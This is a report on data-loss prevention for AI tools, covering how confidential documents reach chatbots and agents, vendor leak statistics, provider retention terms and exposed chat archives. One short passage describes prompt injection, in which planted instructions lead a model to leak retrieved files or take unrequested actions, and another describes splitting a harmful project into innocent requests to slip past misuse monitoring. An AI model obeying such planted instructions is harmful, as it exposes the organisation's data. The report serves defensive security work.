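# Data-Loss Prevention for AI: Screening Documents for Personal, Confidential and Market-Sensitive Information

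## What data-loss prevention is and where AI changes it

Data-loss prevention (DLP) is the software and rules an organisation uses to inspect information as it is transferred and to stop, alter or record transfers that break its policy. It was developed around email, web uploads and USB sticks, but now also has to cover chatbots and other AI systems, which take in a lot of company text and send text back out.

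Suppose an analyst in the finance department of a listed company pastes a draft of the quarterly earnings release, due out in nine days, into a chatbot and asks for a summary that the chief executive can read in a minute. The instruction and the pasted draft together are the prompt, and the company that runs the model and receives the prompt is the provider. The provider now has a copy of a draft that had existed only on the employer's systems. The draft contains information that an early reader could trade on, known in securities law as material non-public information (MNPI).

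If the chatbot is a workplace assistant with access to the company's files, the analyst doesn't need to paste anything. When the analyst asks about this quarter's margins, the assistant searches the files, finds the draft and adds passages from it to the prompt, a process called retrieval. If the assistant also has an email tool and the analyst asks it to send the summary to the board, it is working as an agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools. An agent, like a person, can send the email to the wrong address.

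### What the checks did before chatbots

The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* defines DLP as procedures and mechanisms that keep sensitive data inside a security boundary. The wording goes back to a 2010 article by Liu and Kuhn. In practice, the boundary was the edge of the company's network and the ports of its laptops.

Microsoft's Purview is a typical example of the design. An administrator writes a policy by choosing which places to watch, what counts as a match and what action follows. The places include email, shared folders, chat messages, and Windows and Mac computers. A condition might be that somebody is emailing 95 Social Security numbers to a recipient outside the company. When it finds a match, Purview can warn the sender, block the transfer but allow an override and record the sender's justification, or block the transfer without allowing an override. It can also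 restrict copying to a USB drive and quarantine a stored file. By default, it records every monitored event in an audit log.

Purview scans both old and new files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, but in email it scans only new messages. Microsoft advises administrators to run a new policy first in simulation mode, where it takes no action, because a badly tuned rule stops legitimate work.

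If the analyst had emailed the draft to a personal account, a system like this would have had plenty of information to check, including the whole file, perhaps a "Confidential" label stored in it, a sender in finance, and a recipient at a consumer email service. DLP has always been mainly a safeguard against carelessness. It is less effective against a determined thief, who can defeat inspection by encrypting a file or changing its format.

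### Samsung's ban and its reversal

Samsung Electronics is an example of carelessness. In early April 2023, Korean media reported that several employees had put sensitive material into ChatGPT. *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023) describes two of the cases. One employee reportedly uploaded confidential source code while asking for help with a faulty database, and another shared an entire meeting to have ChatGPT write the minutes. Both were doing ordinary work. The worry was where the text would go next, because OpenAI could at the time use what people typed into ChatGPT to train its models.

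At the start of May Samsung restricted the tools, threatened violators with penalties up to dismissal, and soon clarified that the ban was temporary. KED Global's *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* reports that staff in the consumer-devices division (DX) could not use ChatGPT, Google Bard or Bing's chatbot on computers, tablets or phones at work. Outside work they could use chatbots but could not enter company information. Other employers took similar steps. Amazon had warned its staff in January, and Fortune (2023) named JPMorgan and Bank of America among the banks that had reportedly banned ChatGPT.

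A ban on AI tools is the crudest form of DLP, because it blocks a destination without inspecting what people send there. *How to Build AI Prompt Guardrails* (2025), guidance from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, argues against bans mainly because they push people towards tools that the employer cannot see. Netskope, a security company, describes the same pattern, in which workers sign in to AI services through personal accounts long before their employers deploy approved ones.

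Samsung has since changed course. Song's *We Need ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026) reports that staff used an in-house model, Samsung Gauss, after the ban. By June 2026 the DX division had adopted ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and the semiconductor division, which has the most to lose from a leaked design, was pushing to bring in ChatGPT and Gemini. The DX launch followed a pilot with roughly 2,500 employees, according to Herald Business' *DX division to launch ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude on Friday*. OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) reports that later that month the business version of ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex became available to all Samsung Electronics staff in Korea and all DX staff worldwide. Digital Today reported that only employees who complete security training get access, and that Gauss stays in service alongside the outside tools.

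Large employers now mostly have to decide which text staff may put into chatbots, rather than whether staff may use them at all, but the inspection this requires is lagging. In Microsoft's *2026 Data Security Index*, 47% of surveyed organisations were putting controls on generative AI in place, up eight percentage points from 2024. Electronics Media, reporting Netskope's research, said half of organisations had DLP for generative AI apps.

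Approved tools can also expose sensitive data. *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a survey of 400 IT security decision-makers at large British and American companies, commissioned by BlackFog, a security vendor. Some 47% had experienced exposure of sensitive data through AI tools, and among organisations that had suffered a data incident, 77% said an approved tool was involved. If people do most of their AI work in the tools their employer pays for, most of the accidents will happen there too, so the 77% doesn't show that approved tools are riskier than others. But it does mean that organisations still need to check what people put into them.

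### Four routes in and out

Documents enter or leave AI systems by four routes. For each route, it matters who holds the document before and after.

| Route | Holder before | Holder after |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt:** text that someone sends to a model | The employee and the organisation | The organisation and the provider |
| **Search:** company files that an assistant can retrieve | The organisation, with access for staff who have permission | The organisation, the person who asked, and the provider if it runs the model |
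| **Training:** documents that a developer collects to train or test models | The author, a publisher, a customer or the organisation's own archive | The original holder and the developer, plus possibly users of the model if it can reproduce passages |
| **Output:** text or actions that come out of a model | The organisation and usually the provider | Whoever receives the reply, email, file or tool call |

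*Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 studies and divides the same subject by stage of a model's life, from training and fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) to everyday use, retrieval and agents. That division suits people who build models, but an organisation that wants to know where its earnings draft is is better served by sorting by who holds the data.

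The prompt route is closest to what DLP already did, because text goes from the company to an outsider. On the search route, the worst leak may stay inside the company. Proofpoint's *What Is Data Loss Prevention in the Age of AI?*, a security vendor's guide, gives the example of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a company's SharePoint and OneDrive files. If someone has shared a sensitive file too widely, Copilot may surface it to colleagues who should not have it. Those colleagues could already open the file, which had been protected only because nobody looked for it.

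In the training route, developers collect web pages, code repositories and public datasets on a large scale, remove duplicates and filter for quality, as Chen and colleagues describe. Developers then fine-tune on more targeted data, which may well be a company's own documents. Text sent in prompts can also become training material. Samsung faced this problem in 2023, after an employee sent text for help with a database.

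Problems on the output route can come from carelessness or attack. In Proofpoint's example of carelessness, an agent with access to internal documentation retrieves confidential product plans and shows them in a workflow that outside users can see. The attacks that Chen and colleagues describe rely on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read. A malicious user can put such instructions in a query to extract private files from a retrieval system, and instructions hidden in outside content can lead an agent to take actions nobody asked for.

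A single request can use several of these routes. If the analyst tells an agent to find the draft, summarise it and email the result, the information passes through the search, prompt and output routes within seconds, and a check on any one of them covers only part of its path.

### Why a check on whole files catches less

According to ITWeb Brainstorm (2026), the older tools were designed for files sent as email attachments, copied to USB drives or synchronised to the cloud, whereas an employee using a chatbot pastes text. That text changes in three ways that make it harder to recognise.

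Text reaches AI systems in fragments. A paragraph about one region's sales, copied from the draft release, has no file name and usually no label, and it may contain none of the words that a rule looks for. Retrieval software also routinely splits files into chunks to prepare them for search. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that classification then fails, since a passage's confidentiality often depends on its context.

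An AI model can also rewrite the text it is given. Suppose a draft reads "Revenue for the third quarter fell 8 per cent to $412 million, below the guidance given in July", and a chatbot summarises it as "sales came in well short of what we told investors in the summer". A shareholder could still use the summary to decide to sell, but software that searches for the draft's figures or distinctive phrases would miss it because it contains neither. According to Netskope's *Cybersecurity Insiders 2026 Unified Data Security Report*, only 9% of organisations can reliably recognise sensitive data after someone has modified it. That figure appears on a vendor's promotional page, so it is weak evidence of the exact share.

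Finally, an AI assistant mixes the text with other sources. Its answer might take one sentence from the draft, one from last year's published accounts and one from a colleague's email. Each source had its own rules about who could read it, but the answer is new text with no such rules.

The destination is also less useful to a checker when the text is an AI prompt. With email, much of the evidence is in the address, since the same contract may be fine to send to outside counsel but alarming to send to a rival firm. A prompt goes to the same provider whether the analyst wants a comma fixed or a whole quarter's results summarised, so the checker has to rely on the text, the sender and the account used.

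DLP products have expanded to include AI tools. Microsoft Purview can now cover Microsoft's own Copilot, and can inspect web traffic to ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek through the Edge browser or on the network, though Microsoft still marks several of these functions as previews. The software can therefore inspect text pasted into a chatbot, but recognizing that the text is confidential is a separate and harder problem.

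### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure how well a detector works. Recall is the share of sensitive items that it finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Suppose a detector screens ten documents, four of which are confidential, and flags five, of which three are confidential. Its recall is three out of four, or 75%, and its precision is three out of five, or 60%. It missed one confidential document and flagged two harmless ones.

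Precision and recall are each easy to raise on their own. A detector that flags all ten documents has perfect recall but 40% precision, while one that correctly flags only the most obvious document has perfect precision but 25% recall. Either figure alone is therefore weak evidence of how well a product works.

A sample in which four of ten documents are confidential also makes a detector look more precise than it would be if confidential documents were rarer. Suppose that 10 prompts in 1,000 are sensitive, and that a detector finds nine of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It produces nine correct alarms and about 50 false ones, a precision of roughly 15%, and somebody has to deal with all 59. If the system blocks flagged prompts automatically, it stops about 50 pieces of legitimate work.

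*DLP in the AI Era* (2026), a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 433 IT and security professionals, found that false positives and pressure from the business limited how strictly organisations enforced their DLP rules. Among respondents who had experienced data loss, only 16% said that DLP blocked their most significant incident before the data left. That figure probably understates how well DLP works, because organisations whose tools stopped everything would have no loss to report and so would not be counted. The survey's sponsor, Jazz Security, sells a replacement for rule-based DLP.

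Only 29% of respondents could routinely produce a 30-day report of the sensitive data their staff had sent to generative AI tools. Even that report would list only what a detector had recognised. Because no log records what the detector missed, an organisation cannot calculate the detector's recall from its own records and has to measure it on test documents that someone has already marked by hand.

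## What is screened for and how much reaches AI tools

People have to agree on what counts as sensitive before they can mark test documents by hand. Most organisations start from the kinds of information laws or contracts already protect. Lawmakers didn't define those kinds with software in mind, and programs can recognise some far more easily than others.

### What laws and contracts protect

The table lists the categories from easiest to hardest to detect. A card number follows a fixed format, so a program can search for the pattern. Names and official markings are weaker clues, and for the categories at the bottom of the table, a program must rely mostly on the meaning of the text.

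| Category | Rule that protects it | Example | What a program could recognise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Payment card data** | PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard | A customer's card number in a refund query | A fixed format with a check digit |
| **Credentials** | No law of their own, but general duties to secure systems | A live key in a request that a developer wants to debug | A fixed format for many keys, though a password can be any string |
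| **Official identity numbers** | Data-protection law, such as the EU's GDPR | A payroll list with Social Security numbers | A fixed format |
| **Government-restricted documents** | Classification rules and secrecy laws | A briefing headed "Secret" | A marking |
| **Other personal data** | Data-protection law | A performance review with a name and salary | A name, email address or phone number |
| **Health data** | Stricter GDPR rules, and HIPAA in the United States | Insurance claims with names and diagnosis codes | A name close to a medical term or code |
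| **Source code** | Trade-secret law and copyright | A company's own function, pasted to find a bug | The look of code, but not who owns it |
| **Privileged legal material** | Legal privilege | A lawyer's memo on whether to settle | Sometimes a marking or a lawyer's name, otherwise the meaning |
| **Other trade secrets** | Trade-secret law and confidentiality agreements | A draft patent application | Mostly the meaning |
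| **MNPI** | Insider-dealing law | A draft earnings release nine days before publication | Only the meaning, together with the date |

Personal data is the broadest category. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so it protects a remark about "the only Finnish engineer in the Leeds office" as well as a passport number. An organisation needs a legal ground to use such data, which includes pasting it into a chatbot.

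Health data gets stricter treatment under GDPR, which forbids its use unless a listed exception applies, such as explicit consent or the provision of medical care. Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, describes a worker at a GP practice who entered patients' medical data into a chatbot, against the practice's rules.

In the United States, whether the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects a health record depends on who holds it. The act binds health insurers, most healthcare providers and the contractors that handle records for them. *Data Leakage Through AI Prompts*, a collection of examples from the security vendor Zscaler, includes a benefits administrator who pastes employees' insurance claims into a chatbot to get a monthly summary. HIPAA would usually protect those claims because they are a health plan's records. It normally would not cover a manager's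 email mentioning that one of the same employees is off work with depression, because that is an employment record. Software would have to know where each text came from to apply the right rule.

The rules for card data are mostly contractual. Card companies require shops and payment processors to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Under the standard, these businesses must make stored card numbers unreadable and may not keep the security code once a payment has gone through.

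Companies guard credentials because they give access to systems. In Zscaler's example, a developer whose requests to another service keep failing pastes one of the requests into a chatbot with the live key still in it. The leak is serious, but the developer can cancel the key and issue another, whereas a patient can't replace a leaked diagnosis.

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act and the EU's 2016 directive, information qualifies as a trade secret only if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Checks on what staff paste into chatbots can be evidence of such steps, and a company with no checks might have a harder time in court.

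The Future of Privacy Forum's *Generative AI for Organizational Use* (2024), guidance that draws on more than 30 practitioners, advises employers to keep trade secrets, confidential information and personal data out of prompts when the tool's terms don't make clear whether the data is protected. The same text might therefore be allowed in one chatbot but not in another.

Legal privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer from an opponent in court, and the client can lose it by showing them to outsiders. Lawyers often mark these documents "Privileged and confidential", but many put the same line at the foot of every email, so it is an unreliable sign that a document is privileged. Government markings are more dependable because officials have to apply them. In a classified American document, each paragraph normally has its own mark, such as (S) for secret, which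 may survive when someone copies the paragraph. Few companies label individual paragraphs.

MNPI stops being sensitive once it is public, so the same words can be sensitive on Monday and harmless after Tuesday's announcement. In another Zscaler example, a finance analyst uploads a spreadsheet of actual third-quarter figures so that a chatbot can build a forecast. Zscaler classes the file as confidential financial data, but it could also be MNPI if the company is listed and hasn't reported the quarter. A program would need the reporting calendar to check whether the quarter has been reported.

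### What 410 million violations are

The most quoted count of sensitive data going to AI tools comes from Zscaler, whose customers route their staff's web traffic through its servers. The *ThreatLabz 2026 AI Security Report* (2026) reports 410,181,006 DLP policy violations involving ChatGPT. A footnote in the report shows that the violation data covers only June to December 2025, although Zscaler's list of examples describes the figure as the total for a single year. At the same pace, a full year would have produced about 700 million violations.

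Zscaler counts a violation when a policy stops sensitive information from leaving through an AI application, so the 410 million violations are blocked transfers. Zscaler adds that without its product all this data would have reached outside models, which assumes that the rules never flagged data by mistake. Like any DLP log, the count also omits any sensitive data the rules missed.

The kinds of violation suggest what the rules were looking for. The most common kind across all AI tools was "name leakage", followed by US Social Security numbers. Seven of the top ten are numbers with a fixed format, including card numbers and the British, Canadian and Australian equivalents of a health or social insurance number. Two of the seven are public: Japanese company numbers and the identifiers the US government gives to doctors and other healthcare providers. The list also includes source code and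 medical information, but not contracts, legal advice or unpublished results, although employees surely paste those too. The ranking matches the top half of the table above, which covers information that is easy to recognize.

Zscaler also published the number of transactions, roughly meaning web requests, for each application. Dividing one figure by the other gives a rate.

| Application | Transactions, 2025 | Violations, June–December 2025 | Violations per 10,000 transactions |
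|---|---|---|---|
| Codeium (coding assistant) | 42.3 billion | 242.3 million | 57 |
| Claude | 2.9 billion | 14.4 million | 51 |
| ChatGPT | 120.2 billion | 410.2 million | 34 |
| GitHub Copilot | 11.3 billion | 31.2 million | 28 |
| Google Gemini | 2.6 billion | 0.8 million | 3 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 25.5 billion | 1.9 million | 0.7 |

These rates are too low because they were calculated by dividing seven months of violations by twelve months of transactions, but this affects every row in much the same way. ChatGPT's true rate is between 34 and 58 per 10,000, depending on how its traffic was spread over the year.

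The gap between ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot is almost fiftyfold. Many customers may have approved Copilot for internal documents and apply fewer rules to it, or Zscaler may inspect less of what goes into it. Either explanation is more likely than office workers being fifty times more careful in one chatbot than in the other. The count therefore measures the rules at least as much as staff behaviour.

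Grammarly, the writing assistant, had the most traffic of any AI application, at 327 billion transactions, but isn't among the ten applications with the most violations. Zscaler's customers blocked 171 billion of those transactions, more than half. An organisation that blocks an application outright doesn't need to inspect the text, so a ban can lower the violation count.

Banks and insurers seem to have relied heavily on blocking. In Zscaler's table, finance and insurance has a figure of 39.1%, which must be its share of all blocked AI transactions because the figures add up to 100% across industries. Since the sector accounted for only 23.3% of the traffic, it would have blocked about two thirds of its own transactions, not the roughly 40% given in Zscaler's text.

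### Growth in the totals

Zscaler reports that data-loss prevention violations involving ChatGPT rose 99.3% in a year, while all AI transactions rose 91%. If ChatGPT's traffic grew at about the average pace, most of the increase in violations came from greater use, and each transaction was only slightly more likely to violate a rule than a year earlier.

Even the 99.3% rise should be read with caution. A rise of that size to 410 million implies about 206 million ChatGPT violations in the earlier period. But Claremont Graduate University's *Zscaler's 2025 Report Reveals Massive AI-Driven Data Loss* (2025), which summarizes an earlier Zscaler study, gives 4.2 million violations across AI applications for all of 2024. Zscaler presumably changed what it counts or which traffic it covers, so the two reports can't be used together to measure a trend.

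Zscaler reported that the data its customers' staff sent to AI tools grew 93%, to 18,033 terabytes. That figure covers all data, sensitive or not, but a press article, *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* (Palmer, 2026), presented it as growth in sensitive data.

Netskope's figures separate growth in use from growth in violations more clearly. Netskope found that the average organisation among its customers saw 223 incidents a month of staff sending sensitive data to generative AI apps, twice as many as a year before. Electronics Era, reporting on the same research, describes the 223 as attempts and says the average organisation sent 18,000 prompts a month, up from 3,000.

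That makes about 12 incidents per 1,000 prompts. A year earlier the rate would have been around 37 per 1,000, so it fell by two thirds while the total doubled. Staff may have become more careful, or they may have begun using chatbots for more routine questions with nothing sensitive in them. It isn't possible to tell which from the averages, but it is misleading to report only that incidents have doubled.

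Netskope's breakdown of violations by data type varies with where its customers are. SecurityBrief Asia reports that from June 2025 to July 2026, regulated data (mostly personal, health and financial records covered by law) and source code each made up 35% of violations, intellectual property 20%, and passwords and keys 10%. Digiworld's *Always-on AI puts European data governance under pressure* reports that regulated data accounted for 59% in Europe and source code for 15%, though those figures also include personal cloud apps. European employees may well paste more personal data, but companies subject to GDPR also have more reason to write rules that detect it, which would raise its share of recorded violations.

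### Cyberhaven's 40%

Cyberhaven sells software that tracks data as employees copy and move it between applications. Its *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026), which covers hundreds of thousands of employees at 222 companies, found that 39.7% of interactions with AI tools involved sensitive data. An interaction is an event such as a prompt or a copy and paste, and each counts once, whether it contains a single customer's name or a whole contract. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much of the data sent to AI is sensitive, though people often repeat it that way.

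Cyberhaven counted data as sensitive if its customers' own rules marked it that way, and left out customers who mark everything as sensitive. That exclusion was sensible, but it doesn't cover a company that marks its entire sales database. If a salesperson there copies one harmless line from the database into a chatbot, the event may well count as sensitive.

The three vendors' rates range from about 40% of interactions at Cyberhaven to 1.2% of prompts at Netskope and well under 1% of transactions at Zscaler. The difference in units explains part of the gap, since one chat can generate many web requests. Different definitions of sensitive data probably explain more. A rule that looks for Social Security numbers will rarely flag ordinary office text, whereas a rule that covers everything from a labeled database will flag text often. Neither kind of rule measures how much harm the text could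 do if it leaked.

Cyberhaven also sorted everything employees put into AI tools by subject. Sales material made up 14.5%, research 10.7%, code 8.3%, human-resources material 6.2%, finance 4.2% and health records 1.9%, with about a third in an "other" category. Finance's small share still matters because one early look at a quarter's results is enough to trade on.

SC Media cites Cyberhaven research from 2024 in which up to 27.4% of the data that employees sent to chatbots was sensitive. The 39.7% is a share of interactions, not data, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show a trend. A six-month update, Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report* (2026), found that uploads, downloads, and copying and pasting in AI applications rose from 21.2 million events in June 2025 to 38.1 million in June 2026, but it doesn't include a new figure for the sensitive share.

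Cyberhaven's data on accounts is arguably more useful to a security team than its headline figure. Its browser extension can detect which account an employee has signed in with. At its customers, 32.3% of ChatGPT use and 58.2% of Claude use went through personal accounts. Employers usually have no contract covering those accounts and cannot see their history.

SC Media also reports findings from Harmonic Security, another vendor, that files rather than pasted text accounted for 79.7% of exposures of credit card data to AI tools and 68.8% of exposures of employees' personal data. A check that reads only the text entered in the chat box would miss most of these exposures.

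### Surveys

The vendors' counts come from traffic, while BlackFog surveyed people. McCague (2026) announced the results for the company in *47% of security leaders have experienced sensitive data exposure through AI tools*. The survey's 77% figure for approved tools has been reported in two ways. Coker (2026), in *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Tools*, wrote that 77% of the incidents involved a company-approved tool. BlackFog's chief executive, whom Mitchell quotes, said it was 77% of the organisations that reported exposure. A company with nine incidents on personal accounts and one on an approved chatbot would count towards the chief executive's 77%, even though only a tenth of its incidents involved an approved tool. If the chief executive's version is right, about 145 of the 400 respondents, or 36%, had at least one exposure involving an approved tool.

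Respondents to the same survey may not know how much has leaked, since only 48% could provide any record of the types of data that had left through AI tools. Nearly all had a policy on AI use, but 35% had a written list of what staff must not enter and no technical means of enforcing it. A manager in that position learns of an exposure if somebody admits it or complains. The problem starts before any data reaches a chatbot. Fortune (2026) reports that in research commissioned by Thales, a defence and security company, only 34% of organisations knew where all their data was.

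BlackFog's 47% could therefore be too low, or too high if some respondents counted prompts that their software had blocked. With 400 respondents, the margin of sampling error is about five percentage points either way, which is small compared with the uncertainty over what each respondent meant by exposure.

The National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit organisation, and CybSafe, which sells security-awareness software, polled 6,500 people in seven countries. ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, reports that 43% said they had shared sensitive workplace information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge. Of those, 50% mentioned internal company documents, 44% client data and 42% financial data.

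Those answers cover some of what Zscaler's ranking misses, because an employee knows that a document is internal even when it contains no number or name that software would catch. But people differ in what they call sensitive, and some won't admit to breaking a rule even in an anonymous survey. The survey also can't show how often people shared sensitive data, or whether "financial data" meant an unpublished result or a travel budget.

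### What regulators hear

The nearest thing to a vendor-independent count comes from data-protection authorities, because GDPR requires organisations to report many breaches of personal data. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, received more than 44,000 breach reports in 2025, up from about 38,000 in 2024. These cover breaches of every kind, from ransomware to letters sent to the wrong address.

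According to Computable, the authority had received several reports of employees sharing patients' or customers' data with a chatbot, and Pinsent Masons, a law firm, says such reports are increasing. *AI in the Workplace* (Westhoeve, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which the city of Eindhoven reported a leak after employees had uploaded personal data about residents and colleagues to public AI tools. Westhoeve, a lawyer, attributes the leak to ignorance and convenience, and notes that its scope was unclear.

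The Dutch authority's "several" reports are compatible with Zscaler's hundreds of millions of violations because the two figures count different things. Zscaler counts what software stopped, including false alarms. The Dutch authority hears only about personal data that got out, and only when the organisation noticed, judged that there was a risk to the people concerned, and reported it. An organisation that doesn't know what its staff paste into chatbots will therefore have little to report.

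The authority's figures also don't cover anything in the table that isn't personal data. A Samsung employee's upload of source code to ChatGPT in 2023 may have mattered a great deal to Samsung, but companies don't have to report a leak of code alone to a data-protection regulator.

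## What can happen to a document sent to an AI provider

If no check stops the analyst, the draft earnings release goes into a chatbot nine days before publication. The provider's servers split the text into tokens (words and pieces of words) and run them through the model, which writes the summary. This doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so a stranger who asks the chatbot about the company a minute later won't get the draft.

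The lasting copies are in the systems around the model. The chat goes into the analyst's history, and the provider may log it to check for misuse. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days for its API, the interface that a company's own software uses to send prompts. It may also hold an encrypted, partly processed form of the prompt for up to 24 hours on the machine that ran the model, to speed up repeated requests.

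People can read some of these copies. Under its consumer terms, OpenAI lets authorised staff and contractors open chats to investigate abuse or a security incident, answer a support request, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. It logs every access and asks users not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want anyone to review.

When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI removes it within 30 days, unless it must keep the chat for security or legal reasons or has already unlinked it from the user's account. Unlinking protects the user's identity but does little to protect a draft earnings release, because the company's name is in the text.

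### Consumer and business terms

Much depends on which account the analyst used. The table compares the terms of OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Personal account, training** | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, if the user allows it |
| **Personal account, storage** | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | The same, plus up to five years in de-identified form if the user allows training |
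| **API, training** | Only if the customer opts in | Only if the customer opts in |
| **API, storage** | Up to 30 days, longer for some features | Up to 30 days, longer for some features |
| **Zero retention** | For approved customers, with exceptions | By agreement, with exceptions |

Changing a data setting doesn't necessarily affect older chats. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that an opt-out applies to new conversations, so a page pasted last month may already be in a training set. Anthropic (2025) gave its existing consumer users until 8 October 2025 to decide whether it could train on their chats, and lengthened storage to five years for those who agreed. The choice covers new chats and any old ones the user resumes.

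OpenAI may keep a copy of a temporary ChatGPT chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes, even though the chat does not appear in the user's history and is not used for training.

Google's consumer terms allowed longer storage. In 2025 Google kept chats in its Gemini app for 18 months by default. If human reviewers had read a chat, it kept that chat for up to three years, even if the user deleted it. Google didn't train on prompts from companies that paid for its API, but stored them for 55 days to check for misuse.

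Business terms help only if staff use the business account, and Cyberhaven's figures on personal accounts suggest that many don't.

### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider does not keep the prompt or the answer after responding. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also promises that OpenAI staff cannot review the content. Organisations have to apply for ZDR, and OpenAI decides which of them get it.

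The promise covers only some features of the API. For ordinary text requests, OpenAI ignores any instruction to store the reply, so a programmer can't undo the protection by mistake. But a contract uploaded to OpenAI's file store, or data stored by its hosted service for agents, stays there until somebody deletes it, even if the organisation has ZDR. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* makes a similar exception for files. If a model calls an outside company's tool, that company's retention rules apply to whatever the tool receives. OpenAI also keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them.

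Providers have a reason to keep logs because some misuse is visible only across many requests. An attacker can split a harmful project into innocent-looking questions, and a system that deletes each one right after answering it won't detect the pattern. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic therefore required business customers to accept 30 days of storage to use its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic applies its rules for these models wherever customers use them, including on other companies' cloud platforms.

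In August 2026, OpenAI previewed a system that leaves the text on infrastructure the customer controls. Automated systems there look for patterns across related requests and send OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. The Stack reports that Anthropic followed in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, under which customers store the data in their own cloud accounts and set retention periods, while Anthropic's systems monitor it for misuse.

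Both designs reduce what the provider holds, but the customer must protect an archive of its own prompts. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from particular customers for particular models, after written notice. A security team that approved a tool because of its ZDR terms therefore needs to check those terms again whenever its staff move to a new model.

### Exposed chats

Any stored chat can leak, and the company that leaks it may not be the one that made the model. 302.ai resells access to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models. In October 2026, researchers at the news site Cybernews found that it had left 17.6 million files (22.72 terabytes) in a storage area that anyone could open. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) gives the fullest account.

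All but about half a terabyte of that was images, video and audio. The rest included more than 144,000 chat logs, with users' prompts, the replies and the time of each exchange. Some contained home addresses and dates of birth. There were also more than 26,000 compressed archives of conversations, some with the files users had attached, and documents that people seemed to have uploaded for private analysis. Abdullahi (2026), in *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*, lists business documents among the contents. One company had run its customer-support chatbot through the service.

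302.ai took the data offline after the researchers contacted it. The researchers found no evidence that criminals had copied anything, and the leak didn't involve a breach at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. But it still exposed the customer contracts in the archive. Even if a model provider deletes its own copy of a document on time, the intermediary's copy remains.

A similar mistake exposed Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes questions on to other companies' models. 404 Media reports that an independent researcher could access 300 million messages from more than 25 million users because outsiders could easily sign in to the app's database. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) attributes this to a well-known error in setting up Firebase, Google's service for running apps. The files held each user's complete chat history, which would have included any text they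 had pasted.

Model providers also make such mistakes. Nolan (2025), in *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories*, reports that a cloud-security firm found one at the Chinese developer DeepSeek just as DeepSeek's app became popular. Sometimes users' own actions make exposure possible. In July 2026, at least 200 Claude conversations that users had shared through links turned up in Google's search results, according to TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details*.

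In all these cases, outsiders found the data and reported it. Thieves don't report what they find, so public reports can't show how often they read stored prompts. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a test designed to find out. HD Moore and colleagues at Dragos, a security company, sent AI services about two million prompts containing canary tokens, which are fake secrets that alert their owner when somebody uses them. Each token was unique to one prompt, so any use of it showed which prompt had leaked and which service had received it.

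The test ran from July to November 2026. BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*, reports that third parties opened the planted web addresses and used the planted Amazon cloud credentials. Dragos concluded that attackers had breached three providers. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* adds that attackers used some of the secrets even though the requests were sent with a zero-data-retention (ZDR) setting. It also reports that OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes prompts to many model-hosting companies, has removed three providers.

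A login with the bait credentials is stronger evidence of theft than a visit to the bait web address. Automated software, such as a security scanner, may open an address without anyone having stolen it, but nobody has an innocent reason to log in with a stranger's credentials. The test would also miss a thief who read a prompt and didn't use the bait, so three is the minimum number of breaches among the services tested. The results show that the protection a ZDR setting gives depends on the company that receives the prompt, and a customer of a marketplace may not know which company that is. They don't show that the largest providers ignore their ZDR contracts.

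### Court orders

A court can make a provider keep chats that it would delete under its own terms. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted. She was handling the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers had brought against OpenAI in federal court in Manhattan. The publishers suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get round paywalls might be deleting the evidence. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

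The order covered deleted and temporary chats in free and paid personal accounts, ChatGPT's plan for small teams and the ordinary API. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, or API customers with ZDR, for whom OpenAI had no stored text to preserve. OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep the data it had already set aside.

The publishers later got some chats. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million, with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Lawyers and experts could examine the sample under court confidentiality rules, so it was unlikely to reach a user's competitors. The people who wrote the chats were not parties to the case, and most had no reason to expect that anyone would keep their chats for it.

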